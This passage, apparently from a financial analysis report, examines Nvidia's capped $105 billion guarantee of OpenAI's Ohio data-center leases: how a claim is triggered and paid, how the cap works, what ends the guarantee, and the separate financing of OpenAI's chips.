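Most of the $145 billion reduction comes from covering less of the campus. The total guarantee fell by 58%, while the amount per IT-gigawatt fell by about 21%. Covering 4.25 gigawatts at the July rate would have required a guarantee of about $133 billion, so the smaller coverage accounts for roughly $117 billion of the reduction and the lower rate for the remaining $28 billion. If the lower rate is applied first, the smaller coverage accounts for about $93 billion. Its share of the reduction is therefore between 64% and 81%, depending on the order of the calculation.

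Measured by supply, the signed guarantee covers about 5.3 gigawatts at just under $20 billion each. The July figure was $25 billion per gigawatt, or $250 billion for the campus's 10 gigawatts of supply, so the rate again fell by about 21%. The signed rate of $24.7 billion is almost identical to July's $25 billion, but it is per IT-gigawatt. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that Nvidia halved the coverage and changed nothing else.

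The 21% reduction per gigawatt is approximate because the July figure was a round number. The reduction would be about 18% if the sum under discussion was $240 billion, and about 24% if it was $260 billion. In either case, most of the cut would still have come from covering less of the site.

A bigger problem is that the two figures may not measure the same thing. The signed figure is a cap on what Nvidia could have to pay, but the reports don't make clear whether the July figure was a cap, the size of the debt or the total rent. Nvidia also changed what it was guaranteeing. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* presents this change as more important than the smaller sum. If the July plan would have made Nvidia responsible for all the debt, its risk per gigawatt may have fallen by much more than 21%.

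Neither sum can be checked against a loan. When the companies signed, SB Energy had not decided how to finance the campus or how much of the money to borrow, according to sources in Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. The two halves of the campus may also cost different amounts per gigawatt. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to rely largely on the local utility's existing equipment, while later buildings will need new power plants and transmission lines. But some work that serves both halves, such as preparing the site, may have to be done early.

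Nvidia could also eventually guarantee more than $105 billion in Ohio. Nvidia describes the cap in its 8-K, quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026), as applying to its "initial commitment". It can choose to support the rest of the campus later, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* notes that it could then end up spending significantly more.

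Guaranteeing the remaining 3.75 IT-gigawatts at the signed rate would add about $93 billion, for a total of about $198 billion. Nobody has published a price for the extension, so the actual figure could differ. Nvidia could ask for a lower cap on the second half if OpenAI were still losing money, or lenders might no longer need its support. Nvidia can also extend its support in phases, so the total could fall between $105 billion and $198 billion. A $198 billion guarantee would still be about $52 billion less than the sum reported in July. Nvidia would probably never owe that much at one time, since the guarantees on the earlier buildings should shrink as OpenAI pays its rent.

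## When would Nvidia have to pay, and how much?

Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying for a building, and SB Energy then intended to end the lease. The main payment for each building would be the difference between an agreed minimum and what SB Energy recovered from a new tenant or a buyer. Nvidia's total payments for all the buildings can't exceed $105 billion.

Nvidia summarized these terms in its 8-K of August 17. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes the main passages. Nine days later, Nvidia attached the contract to its quarterly report, Form 10-Q, as Exhibit 10.1. The exhibit is a template with blanks for names and dates, and Nvidia blacked out many of the commercial terms. Readers can follow how a claim would proceed, but they can't calculate how much Nvidia would owe.

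### What triggers the guarantee

The tenant in Ohio is an affiliate of OpenAI. A parent company, whose name Nvidia blacked out, has guaranteed everything the affiliate owes under the lease. SB Energy can therefore pursue the parent company as well as the affiliate, and Nvidia's guarantee gives it further protection.

Either of two defaults can trigger Nvidia's guarantee. One is an insolvency default, as defined in the unpublished lease. The other is a monetary default, in which OpenAI fails to pay certain costs due under the lease and nobody makes up the payment in time. In both cases, SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so, which keeps Nvidia out of ordinary disputes over late rent.

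SB Energy doesn't have to end the lease or send OpenAI a termination notice before asking Nvidia to pay. This is probably a precaution in case OpenAI goes bankrupt, because American law makes it hard for a landlord to end a bankrupt tenant's lease. A breach that doesn't involve money, such as misuse of a building, doesn't trigger the guarantee unless it leads to a missed payment.

The contract sets out these steps:

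1. OpenAI misses a payment. SB Energy must promptly tell Nvidia, which may pay on OpenAI's behalf but doesn't have to.
2. If nobody pays before the lease's grace periods run out, OpenAI is in monetary default. (An insolvency default skips this step.)
3. If SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to, it sends Nvidia a formal notice.
4. Nvidia has a "verification period" to check that the conditions have been met, and must pay certain costs during that time. Nvidia blacked out both the length of the period and the description of the costs.
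5. Before the period ends, Nvidia chooses what should happen to the building.
6. If that choice leaves a shortfall, Nvidia pays it. Once it has also paid any outstanding running costs, it owes nothing more on that building.

More than a year could pass between the missed rent and the shortfall payment, since Nvidia can delay its choice in step 5 by up to a year. SB Energy's lenders will still expect interest during that time. Before asking Nvidia to cover running costs, SB Energy must use OpenAI's security deposit and any money from a debt service reserve account, a fund that keeps loan payments going when income stops. SB Energy may also have to use its own money for a period whose length Nvidia redacted.

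As long as Nvidia keeps up certain payments, SB Energy must claim any insurance money for lost rent and take reasonable steps to collect from OpenAI's parent company while it pursues Nvidia. Whatever it collects from either source lowers the limit on Nvidia's liability dollar for dollar. If money arrives after Nvidia has paid the shortfall, SB Energy must hand it over to Nvidia.

### Nvidia's five choices

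| Choice | What happens to the building | What Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant | Amounts due under the lease, but no shortfall |
| Relet | SB Energy looks for a new tenant | Any shortfall against the floor |
| Sell | SB Energy puts the property up for sale | Any shortfall, after allowing for sale costs |
| Let the lease end | The lease terminates | Blacked out |
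| Defer | Nvidia waits for up to a year, then picks one of the other four | Specified running costs during the wait |

Under the published part of the contract, SB Energy must look for a new tenant or a buyer when Nvidia selects that remedy, and Nvidia can go straight to a sale. If Nvidia chooses reletting, SB Energy must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to find a tenant, which means a serious attempt with no promise of success. The Next Web reports that SB Energy must first try to relet the site at the same price, then try to sell it if that fails. The published text doesn't require that order, but it could be among the terms that Nvidia blacked out, one of which restricts Nvidia's choice in some way.

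Taking over the lease would probably appeal to Nvidia most if it had another customer waiting. Its 10-Q already lists $20 billion in future data-center leases that it has signed and expects to pass on to third parties. It could do the same in Ohio, and the site would keep running on Nvidia hardware.

Nvidia would owe rent as a tenant only if it chose to take over a lease. It would then risk being left paying the rent if no customer appeared. The $105 billion cap limits Nvidia's liability as a guarantor, but it might not limit this rent, which would fall under the lease. The terms for taking over a lease could include a separate limit, but Nvidia blacked them out.

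Deferral is useful if OpenAI's trouble looks temporary. Nvidia could cover the running costs for some months while OpenAI raised money, without forcing out the tenant that is buying its chips. Because SB Energy can't end the lease until Nvidia has chosen, a deferral also gives OpenAI up to a year to recover.

### The floor and the shortfall

The contract calls the floor the guaranteed minimum value (GMV). It consists of data-center, power and transmission costs. Power and transmission are included because an SB Energy affiliate will sign long-term agreements to buy electricity for the campus and to ensure that the grid company's upgrades are completed, and those commitments would remain if OpenAI left. Nvidia hasn't published how much of the floor each type of cost makes up.

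In the 8-K, Nvidia describes its payment as "generally equal to" the shortfall between the floor and what SB Energy recovers through a replacement lease or a sale. For one building, that means:

Payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered (or zero, if SB Energy recovers more than the floor)

And for all the buildings together:

Total payments ≤ $105 billion

As an example with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI stops paying soon after a building opens, when the floor is $12 billion. If SB Energy finds a new tenant whose lease is worth $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the remaining $5 billion.

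| Invented floor | Invented recovery | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $14 billion | Nothing |
| $12 billion | $7 billion | $5 billion |
| $12 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| $12 billion | Nothing | $12 billion |

The new tenant would pay rent over many years, but Nvidia would presumably pay the shortfall at once, so the value of the new lease depends on the discount rate, the percentage used to convert future payments into a single sum today. The contract includes this rate, but Nvidia blacked out the number. For example, if the new tenant paid $720 million a year for 15 years, the lease would be worth about $7 billion at a 6% rate and $5.8 billion at 9%. Nvidia would then pay $5 billion at the lower rate or $6.2 billion at the higher one.

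The word "generally" in the 8-K also matters, because Nvidia redacted the full formula. The contract defines SB Energy's rate of return on its own investment, but that term doesn't appear in the published clauses, so it must appear in the redacted ones. It could affect who keeps the surplus when SB Energy recovers more than the floor, or be part of the shortfall calculation.

Nvidia also left out the schedule of floors. Universal Asset Owners expected Nvidia to disclose both the floors and the definition of a satisfactory credit rating in its 10-Q, but Nvidia disclosed neither. Securities rules let a company black out terms that are confidential and not material to investors. It is a little surprising that Nvidia treated the payment formula as immaterial in a contract this large, though it may regard the cap as the figure shareholders need.

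### How the cap works

Under the contract, the $105 billion limit applies to Nvidia's liability, which is what remains after subtracting any money from a new tenant or buyer. State of AI, writing before Nvidia published the contract, had asked whether the limit applied before or after that money was subtracted.

Each guarantee also has its own limit, which Nvidia sets in the same unpublished schedule as the floor. The limit and the floor are probably the same number. If they are, and the overall cap is the sum of the limits, the floors for the nine buildings in the first half of the campus average about $11.7 billion. Nvidia would then reach the cap only if OpenAI defaulted on all nine leases while the floors were near their highest and SB Energy recovered almost nothing.

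That is very unlikely, but the risks on the nine leases are related. If OpenAI failed to pay for one building, the others might be unaffected unless the leases link them, but insolvency would probably affect all nine at once. SB Energy would then need tenants for up to 4.25 IT-gigawatts at the same time, which would lower the price of each building. Nvidia might be able to limit the drop by taking over some leases and having SB Energy sell or relet other buildings.

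Nvidia could owe more than the limit on an individual guarantee, because some running costs don't count toward the limit and one hidden part of the shortfall formula can exceed it. These extra amounts probably fall within the overall $105 billion cap, because Nvidia's 8-K describes that figure as the cap on its "aggregate payment obligation". However, the published wording of the contract leaves some room for doubt.

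### How much could SB Energy recover?

Nvidia's likely cost depends more on how much SB Energy recovers than on the cap. State of AI argues that SB Energy would recover least in the conditions that would trigger the guarantee. No purpose-built AI campus of several gigawatts has ever come up for reletting, so there is no precedent for estimating the recovery.

The argument is strong if OpenAI fails because demand for AI has collapsed, since few other companies would then want the site. It is much weaker if OpenAI fails because it lost its customers to a competitor, which would then need more computing power. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google were reportedly interested in the site before OpenAI signed. A finished campus with a working electricity supply would probably attract them again, though perhaps not at OpenAI's rent.

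Reletting could be harder because the buildings must use Nvidia's computing designs exclusively for at least 20 years from the start of the lease. If that rule binds a replacement tenant, it could put off companies that prefer their own chips, such as Google. Nvidia could presumably waive the rule, and would have a reason to if it otherwise faced a large shortfall payment. But a waiver would let a competitor's chips into a site that Nvidia had guaranteed in order to sell its own.

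### When the guarantee starts and how it shrinks

Nvidia has little or no exposure in Ohio today. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease it covers begins, and the amount rises as SB Energy completes each of nine data centers. Nvidia expects the first data center to enter service in its fiscal year 2029, which begins at the end of January 2028. That is consistent with OpenAI's date of 2028.

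Nvidia doesn't owe a shortfall payment until a building meets agreed "ready for service" conditions. If OpenAI defaulted before then, SB Energy would still have to finish the building to the standard in the lease, as if Nvidia were the tenant. Nvidia could choose a remedy only after that. If SB Energy decided the building wasn't worth finishing, it and Nvidia could agree to stop work, which would end the guarantee. Most of the construction risk therefore stays with SB Energy and its lenders.

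The guarantee may also cover unfinished buildings. The Next Web writes that it attaches only to finished ones, which is correct for the shortfall payment, but the contract also defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment" (RFS stands for ready for service). Nvidia blacked out what this payment includes, and it isn't clear from the published clauses who would owe it or when.

Nvidia expects its guarantee to shrink over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays, but it hasn't published the rate. The table shows two possible schedules for a building with a hypothetical starting floor of $12 billion. In one, the floor falls by the same amount every year. In the other, it follows the balance of a 20-year loan at 6%, which falls slowly at first because the early payments are mostly interest.

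| Years since the lease began | Equal yearly steps | Like a loan balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| 5 | $9.0 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 10 | $6.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 15 | $3.0 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 20 | Nothing | Nothing |

The loan pattern seems more likely, since the guarantee exists to help SB Energy borrow. A late default would cost Nvidia much less than an early one under either pattern. If OpenAI left after ten years and the building could still bring in $7 billion, Nvidia would pay nothing in the first case and $700 million in the second.

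The same two patterns give a rough idea of the whole commitment. Suppose the floors start at a combined $105 billion and three buildings open at the end of each year from 2028 to 2030. Nvidia's maximum exposure would peak at $100 billion to $102 billion at the end of 2030. Ten years later, it would be $47 billion to $62 billion.

### What ends the guarantee

The contract lists nine events that end the guarantee on a building, and Nvidia blacked out three of them. The other six are:

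- OpenAI ends the lease in a way that the lease allows.
- OpenAI or Nvidia pays the shortfall in full.
- OpenAI provides a bank guarantee, a letter of credit or a surety bond from an institution with a high enough credit rating.
- OpenAI or its parent company reaches a specified credit rating.
- A replacement tenant, or a company that guarantees its lease, reaches a specified rating.
- Twenty years pass from the start of the lease.

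State of AI aptly describes the guarantee as a substitute credit rating because of the rating clause. Lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit until OpenAI's own is strong enough. Nvidia blacked out the rating that OpenAI must reach. Investment grade is a reasonable guess, since OpenAI's lack of it is the reason for the guarantee, but the threshold could be higher than the lowest investment-grade rating.

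The clause could leave lenders without a guarantor if OpenAI's credit rating later falls. Under the published wording, the guarantee ends automatically once OpenAI achieves the required rating, and nothing reinstates it after a downgrade. If OpenAI reached the threshold in 2030 and lost the rating in 2033, SB Energy's lenders could have 15 years of rent left and no guarantor. The hidden text might require OpenAI to hold the rating for some time before the guarantee ends. Lenders will presumably know what it contains, since the contract allows SB Energy to share the terms with them in confidence.

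OpenAI's right to end the lease raises a similar problem, because lenders would lose both the rent and the guarantee if OpenAI used it. How serious this is depends on when OpenAI may leave. A right to leave only if SB Energy delivered a building very late would be normal, but lenders would be unlikely to accept a lease that OpenAI could end whenever it chose, because the guarantee would then be nearly useless to them.

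The replacement-tenant clause works in Nvidia's favor. If SB Energy relet a building to a company with a strong credit rating, Nvidia's guarantee for that building would end. If the new tenant were another young AI company, Nvidia could remain the guarantor and face a second default. Nvidia warns in the 10-Q that its obligations "may continue longer than expected" once the guarantee is triggered.

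### Does it cover the buildings or the rent?

Press accounts and Nvidia seem to disagree about what the guarantee covers. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Nvidia is backing the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia says in its essay on the deal that its support also covers parts of the lease and power payments.

The contract has two kinds of payment, which explains most of the difference. Nvidia would pay running costs under the lease while it verified a default or deferred its decision. It would separately pay the shortfall, which depends on what the building can earn from someone else. Nvidia's summary lists both. The Next Web emphasizes the shortfall and mentions running costs only as something Nvidia would cover during a deferral.

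Nvidia would owe nothing if OpenAI kept paying, even if the campus lost half its value in 2035. The guarantee ends after 20 years, and if OpenAI has paid in full by then, Nvidia owes nothing, however little the buildings are worth. The Next Web also calls the guarantee "a promise about an object, not about a tenant" and compares it with a car lease. This is misleading, because a residual value guarantee in a car lease typically covers what the car is worth when the lease ends, even if the customer has made every payment.

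So OpenAI's failure triggers the guarantee, and the value of the buildings determines how much Nvidia pays. Futurum similarly argues that lenders can assess land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, and that the harder risk is the tenant, which Nvidia has absorbed. However, the floor resembles unpaid rent more than a property valuation, because it consists of costs that SB Energy needs to recover and falls as OpenAI pays them. The distinction between buildings and rent still matters to lenders, because they can expect only temporary help with some costs and later a single payment for whatever the building can't earn elsewhere, whereas under an ordinary rent guarantee they could expect Nvidia to keep making OpenAI's payments.

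### OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia

According to the 8-K, OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for "any and all amounts actually paid". State of AI argues that this promise is circular because Nvidia pays only if OpenAI can't, so OpenAI would owe Nvidia money only when it was unable to repay it.

That is mostly right about insolvency but goes too far about missed payments. A company can run out of cash for a few months and still have a valuable business. Suppose a funding round closed six months late and Nvidia paid a hypothetical $500 million in running costs in the meantime. OpenAI could repay that from the new money, and would have a strong reason to because it would still need Nvidia's chips. Nvidia might then recover everything.

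A bankruptcy in which OpenAI kept operating could also go reasonably well for Nvidia. A company that reorganizes under court protection can choose which leases to keep, and it generally has to make up missed payments on those leases. OpenAI would probably want to keep at least some of its Ohio buildings, since it needs computers to serve customers. Nvidia would then have a fair chance of recovering its running costs and might never owe a shortfall.

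Nvidia would do worst if OpenAI abandoned the lease. Nvidia has disclosed no collateral behind OpenAI's promise, so it would probably share what OpenAI had left with the other unsecured creditors. If they received 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would recover $1 billion of the $5 billion payment in the earlier example. Nvidia would also have to wait, because the contract puts its claim behind SB Energy's until SB Energy has received the full shortfall.

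Even $1 billion may be too high, because American bankruptcy law limits what a landlord can claim for the lost years of a lease. The landlord can claim one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. Any overdue rent is added to that. A guarantor that has paid the landlord generally can't claim more than the landlord could have. If the building's rent were $1 billion a year and OpenAI left soon after moving in, the claim might shrink to about $3 billion and bring Nvidia $600 million. A court might treat the power and transmission costs differently, since they aren't ordinary rent.

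Nvidia got more protection in its earlier guarantees for small cloud companies. Those companies have put $712 million in escrow, about 20% of Nvidia's maximum exposure of $3.5 billion. The same share in Ohio would be $21 billion, which OpenAI could hardly afford to set aside.

Nvidia doesn't treat the promise as full protection either. In the risk section of its 10-Q, it warns that it may not recover the money "promptly or in full". It also says there that the promise covers "certain losses", which is narrower than its description in the 8-K. The promise would help mainly in a temporary default, and would do little to reduce Nvidia's loss if OpenAI collapsed.

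### The option on the other half of the campus

According to its 10-Q, Nvidia's option on the rest of the campus is to provide more credit support for OpenAI's leases, in phases, as the site grows. In its press release, Nvidia describes this less clearly, as an option "to take" the remaining capacity, which could suggest that it would use the computers itself.

The contract allows Nvidia to add guarantees and includes a method for adjusting the combined floor when it does. The method is in the unpublished schedule, so it isn't clear whether Nvidia has agreed to the terms of an extension or only to a way of recording them.

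Nvidia is most likely to use its option to support the later buildings if OpenAI is growing but still has no satisfactory credit rating, which is roughly OpenAI's position today. If OpenAI had such a rating by the time those buildings needed support, it wouldn't need Nvidia's help. If OpenAI were close to failing, Nvidia would probably refuse.

Nvidia could also gain sales from extending the Ohio arrangement, because part of the computing it hopes to sell for OpenAI's use depends on that extension. This fits The Next Web's report that Nvidia's exclusivity covers only the first half of the campus, but Nvidia's press release describes it as the exclusive provider for the whole campus. The contract's exclusivity rule applies to the buildings it covers, so Nvidia's rights over the remaining buildings may rest on other agreements.

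If Nvidia declined, SB Energy might insist on another guarantor, since it agreed to the first leases "if and only if" Nvidia provided its guarantee. Nvidia's published documents don't require OpenAI to find another guarantor. Any such requirement would most likely be in OpenAI's lease or a side agreement, and the companies haven't published either.

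## How will the chips be paid for?

Nvidia's guarantee covers the site, its power and the buildings, so OpenAI needs separate funding for the computers. In its essay on the deal, Nvidia estimates that the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts would need about 1.5 million GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) per generation of hardware. It expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation. Even the lower figure is well above the guarantee's $105 billion cap, and OpenAI would have to spend a similar amount each time it replaced the hardware.

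In July, the Wall Street Journal reported talks about financing up to $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases. No signed agreement had become public by early December.

### The $350 billion talks

The $350 billion figure comes from the same unnamed people who described the $250 billion guarantee. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), reports that Nvidia was "discussing financing" the purchases, which could mean lending OpenAI the money, guaranteeing loans from others, or finding outside investors. The headline gives the guarantee in Singapore dollars. It also isn't clear whether $350 billion was the price of the chips or the amount OpenAI would borrow.

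Nvidia would struggle to lend $350 billion from its own funds, since that is more than five times the $65.3 billion profit it made in its latest quarter. It could spread the loans over several years as the buildings opened, but its investors were already uneasy about the guarantee, even though it required no cash upfront. A mixture of outside money and Nvidia support seems more likely.

Nvidia's August documents on the Ohio deal don't mention the $350 billion. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a December 5 review of AI hardware financing, lists closed and pending deals, but its only entry for the Ohio campus concerns SB Energy's power plants. The chip talks may have continued in private, ended, or become part of the wider financing program that Nvidia announced on August 10.

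The lack of a deal isn't yet a sign of trouble, because the first 800 megawatts aren't due until 2028. OpenAI could also finance the chips a few buildings at a time. It then wouldn't have to commit now to hardware for buildings that open in 2032, and lenders could see how the first buildings performed before financing later ones.

### Is $350 billion the right size?

The table compares the sum with other estimates for the campus.

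| Estimate | What it covers | Sum | Per IT-gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| July chip talks | Chips for 8 IT-gigawatts | Up to $350 billion | About $44 billion |
| Nvidia's essay | One generation for 4.25 IT-gigawatts | $150–200 billion | $35–47 billion |
| July guarantee talks | Lease and construction debt for 8 IT-gigawatts | About $250 billion | About $31 billion |
| Signed guarantee | Cap for 4.25 IT-gigawatts | $105 billion | About $24.7 billion |

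At Nvidia's rate, one generation of hardware for the whole campus would cost between $282 billion and $376 billion. The $350 billion figure falls within that range, so it is probably the cost of the first full set of computers. The match is only weak evidence that the Journal's sources were right about the talks, because anyone who knew Nvidia's prices could have made the same calculation.

Nvidia's numbers also imply a price of $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including the ordinary processors and networking equipment in the systems.

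The amounts under discussion in July are harder to reconcile with Nvidia's estimate for a complete data center. Hong reports that Nvidia's investor materials put total spending at roughly $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, or $400 billion to $480 billion for 8 gigawatts. The amounts discussed for the chips and the guarantee total $600 billion, or $75 billion per IT-gigawatt.

One possible explanation is that the estimates measure gigawatts differently. The $600 billion estimate works out to $60 billion for each of the campus's 10 gigawatts of supply. The June estimate for the campus, which Reuters described as at least $500 billion at current prices for chips, labor and power, works out to at least $50 billion per gigawatt. Both are consistent with Nvidia's range. But Nvidia measures the site in IT-gigawatts in its essay, and it would be odd for the company to use a different unit in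 its investor materials.

A better explanation is that the guarantee covers more than construction costs. Futurum subtracts the cost of hardware from Nvidia's total and gets roughly $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt for land, power and the building shell. Repaying a 20-year loan of that size at an illustrative 6% would take $17 billion to $35 billion, including interest. The $31 billion per IT-gigawatt discussed in July falls within that range, so it could have included interest.

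The signed deal supports this explanation. Futurum's method gives $42 billion to $85 billion for the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts, less than the $105 billion cap. The floor in Nvidia's contract includes power and transmission costs, while a general estimate for a gigawatt of computing may leave out new power plants and grid lines. So imprecise figures in July probably aren't the only cause of the mismatch.

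### A 20-year building with several sets of chips

The $350 billion would buy only one set of chips. If OpenAI replaced its hardware every five or six years, it would need three or four sets over the 20-year lease, which would cost about $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in total at today's prices. Futurum expects the site to outlast five or more generations of chips, and buying that many would cost even more.

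OpenAI could spend less by keeping older chips for easier work or upgrading some buildings less often. It could spend more, since a new generation of chips might cost more per gigawatt. Nvidia presents the repeated upgrades as an advantage of the site, and they could be, because each generation should do more computing with the same electricity. But OpenAI has to finance every upgrade, and it owes rent on the buildings whether or not it upgrades the chips.

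Nobody knows how long the chips will stay valuable. Nvidia's best evidence that they will last is the A100, a GPU introduced in 2020 that customers still rent for AI work. In an essay on its August program, *NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class*, Nvidia argues that the A100's economic life is approaching a decade. The rentals show that an old GPU can still earn money, but a lender would need to know how much, and whether that covers the cost of its electricity and space. In a full data center, an old chip also takes up power that a newer one could use better.

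Companies that own the chips make more cautious assumptions. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, spreads their cost over six years in its accounts, and used five years until 2023. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the lenders on CoreWeave's most recent loans expect repayment in about four and a half years.

### Why chips are difficult collateral

Collateral is property that a lender can take and sell if the borrower doesn't repay. Its value to the lender depends on its resale price after a default, which may be several years away. For GPUs, that price depends heavily on what Nvidia has released by then. Futurum points out that only Nvidia controls the release schedule, so a bank can't easily predict when a better product will lower the price of the GPUs it has lent against.

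GPU rental prices have risen recently, which is good for lenders. Nvidia reports that the hourly price of an H100, one of its older GPUs, rose 38% on one-year contracts, from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The median price without a long contract rose from about $2.00 to $2.70 between October and June. For the newer B200, reported prices range from $5.30 to $7.05.

These figures are good evidence against the idea that GPUs become worthless as soon as a successor appears. But they cover less than a year, in which computing was scarce, and they come from the company selling the chips. The Ohio lenders would have to worry about prices in the early 2030s.

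Lower hourly prices on longer contracts suggest that the market expects rental prices to fall. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the price of a GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year fixed-price contract. If the six-year price is a fair average and the first year is worth $6.75, the other five years average $3.45, about half as much. This calculation is rough because customers also get a discount for committing to six years.

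Lenders also have trouble finding reliable prices. Nishball and colleagues note that most rental contracts are private, that few good price indices exist, and that lenders lack an active derivatives market for hedging against a fall in prices. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, sells a GPU price index and advises lenders, so it has an interest in describing this as a problem. Still, SpaceX's recent contracts show how much prices can differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, and Google $920 million a month for about 110,000. Anthropic's rate is roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour and Google's is $11.50, in deals signed weeks apart. Google may be getting newer chips or more services, so a bank couldn't value a GPU from these totals alone.

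The size of the Ohio campus would be another problem for the chip lenders. If OpenAI failed, they could have 1.5 million GPUs to rent out or sell from the first half of the site, more than four times as many as Anthropic is renting from SpaceX. Putting them all on the market would lower the price. The GPUs would also be in SB Energy's buildings, and they would earn nothing while being moved. The lenders would therefore probably prefer Nvidia to take over OpenAI's leases and keep the computers running.

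### Ways to finance the hardware

The simplest option for a buyer without enough cash is credit from the seller. Nvidia could let OpenAI pay in installments, or lend it the purchase price. Nvidia would then lose money if OpenAI defaulted, on top of anything it owed under the building guarantee. Suppliers already help fund some of OpenAI's computing elsewhere. In November, Oracle announced that it had secured all the money for its current round of investment, including funds from suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

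OpenAI could also lease the chips. Another company would buy them and rent them to OpenAI for about five years, so OpenAI would need much less cash at the start. The buyer is often a special-purpose company, which exists only to own the equipment and collect the rent. It raises some of the money from investors and borrows the rest against the chips and the lease.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, used this structure for its second data center. The investment firm Apollo (2026) announced in January that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for a $5.4 billion purchase of equipment by a fund called Valor Compute Infrastructure. The financing covered about 65% of the cost. The special-purpose company buys the GPUs directly from the manufacturer and leases them out for five years, according to State Street's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*. The lease is "triple net", meaning the customer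 also pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. If the customer keeps paying, the lender gets its money back without selling any chips.

Lenders often treat the chips as secondary to the customer's payments. According to Nishball and colleagues, they typically want a five-year contract or a guarantee from a large company with an investment-grade rating, and have little interest in other deals. They usually lend 70% to 80% of the hardware's value and want the project to bring in at least $1.30 for every dollar due on the loan.

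CoreWeave's loans show how a strong customer can lower borrowing costs. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave pays an effective interest rate of 7% on an $8.5 billion loan secured on equipment that serves Meta. Loans that CoreWeave guarantees itself cost 9% to 11%, apart from an older one at 15%. The chips behind the loans are broadly similar, so most of the gap probably comes from Meta's promise to pay, although the loans also differ in age and terms.

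OpenAI would be the customer in Ohio, and it isn't investment-grade, so it would have much the same problem financing the chips as the buildings. It would have to pay a higher interest rate, put in more of its own cash, or find another company to guarantee the debt. Broadcom's guarantee for most of Anthropic's $60 billion chip financing is probably the closest precedent, but $350 billion is almost six times as much.

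Nvidia already offers a different kind of support to smaller cloud companies. It promises to rent their GPUs at agreed prices, typically for six years, if they can't find enough customers. In return, it takes part of any rent above those prices. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a cloud company charges customers $6.75 an hour in the first year and Nvidia's agreed price is $3.68. If Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, it gets $1.23 an hour and the cloud company keeps $5.52. The agreed price falls after the first year and averages $2.36 over the six years.

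That average is about 60% of the current six-year market price. Although it is an illustration from the low end of the range, it suggests that Nvidia leaves itself a large margin for falling prices. Similar support might reassure the Ohio lenders, since it would give the chips a minimum income even without OpenAI. But a supplier's promise doesn't always get a loan completed. ZanKore, an Indonesian project, missed an October target for selling its $3.1 billion loan to other lenders, and the terms of Nvidia's support were still unfinished, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

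### What chip leases could cost OpenAI

SpaceX signed a GPU lease on December 1 that gives some idea of current terms. A company managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy up to $51.3 billion of equipment and lease it to SpaceX. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that SpaceX must pay 15% of the cost of each batch before the lessor buys it. SpaceX repays the rest in 19 quarterly installments, plus interest at about 8.28%.

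The deal had changed since October, when Reuters' *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026) described leases of just over five years. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the commitment letter at that stage mentioned quarterly rent but no initial payment. So even SpaceX, which has investment-grade ratings from all three major agencies, had to put in its own cash.

The next table applies the signed terms to Ohio at $44 billion per IT-gigawatt. It assumes all the chips in each column arrive at the same time.

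| | First 800 megawatts | First 4.25 IT-gigawatts | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the hardware | $35 billion | $186 billion | $350 billion |
| Initial payment | $5.3 billion | $28 billion | $53 billion |
| Lease payments in the first year | $8.5 billion | $45 billion | $85 billion |
| Total interest | $6.2 billion | $33 billion | $62 billion |

OpenAI could plausibly manage the payments in the first column if its revenue keeps growing. The payments for 4.25 IT-gigawatts would be harder to manage, because $45 billion is close to all of its current annualized revenue of $50 billion. The buildings will open over several years, so OpenAI would never face the whole-campus payments as shown here. But it would also owe rent for the buildings, and it would probably pay a higher rate than SpaceX's 8.28% unless someone guaranteed the lease. The unguaranteed part of Anthropic's financing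 cost 10%.

OpenAI will need much higher revenue to pay for the chips, however it borrows. Hong reports that, according to Nvidia's investor materials, OpenAI would have to reinvest future revenue to fund its expansion. Leasing lets OpenAI start earning revenue from the chips before it has paid for them, but that helps only if they bring in more than the lease costs.

### Nvidia's $500 billion financing platforms

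On August 10, a week before the Ohio signing, Nvidia announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to create "financing platforms", pools of outside investors' money that would help its customers get computing equipment. The companies aim to raise more than $500 billion over time. The arrangements were still subject to final agreements (Apollo, 2026).

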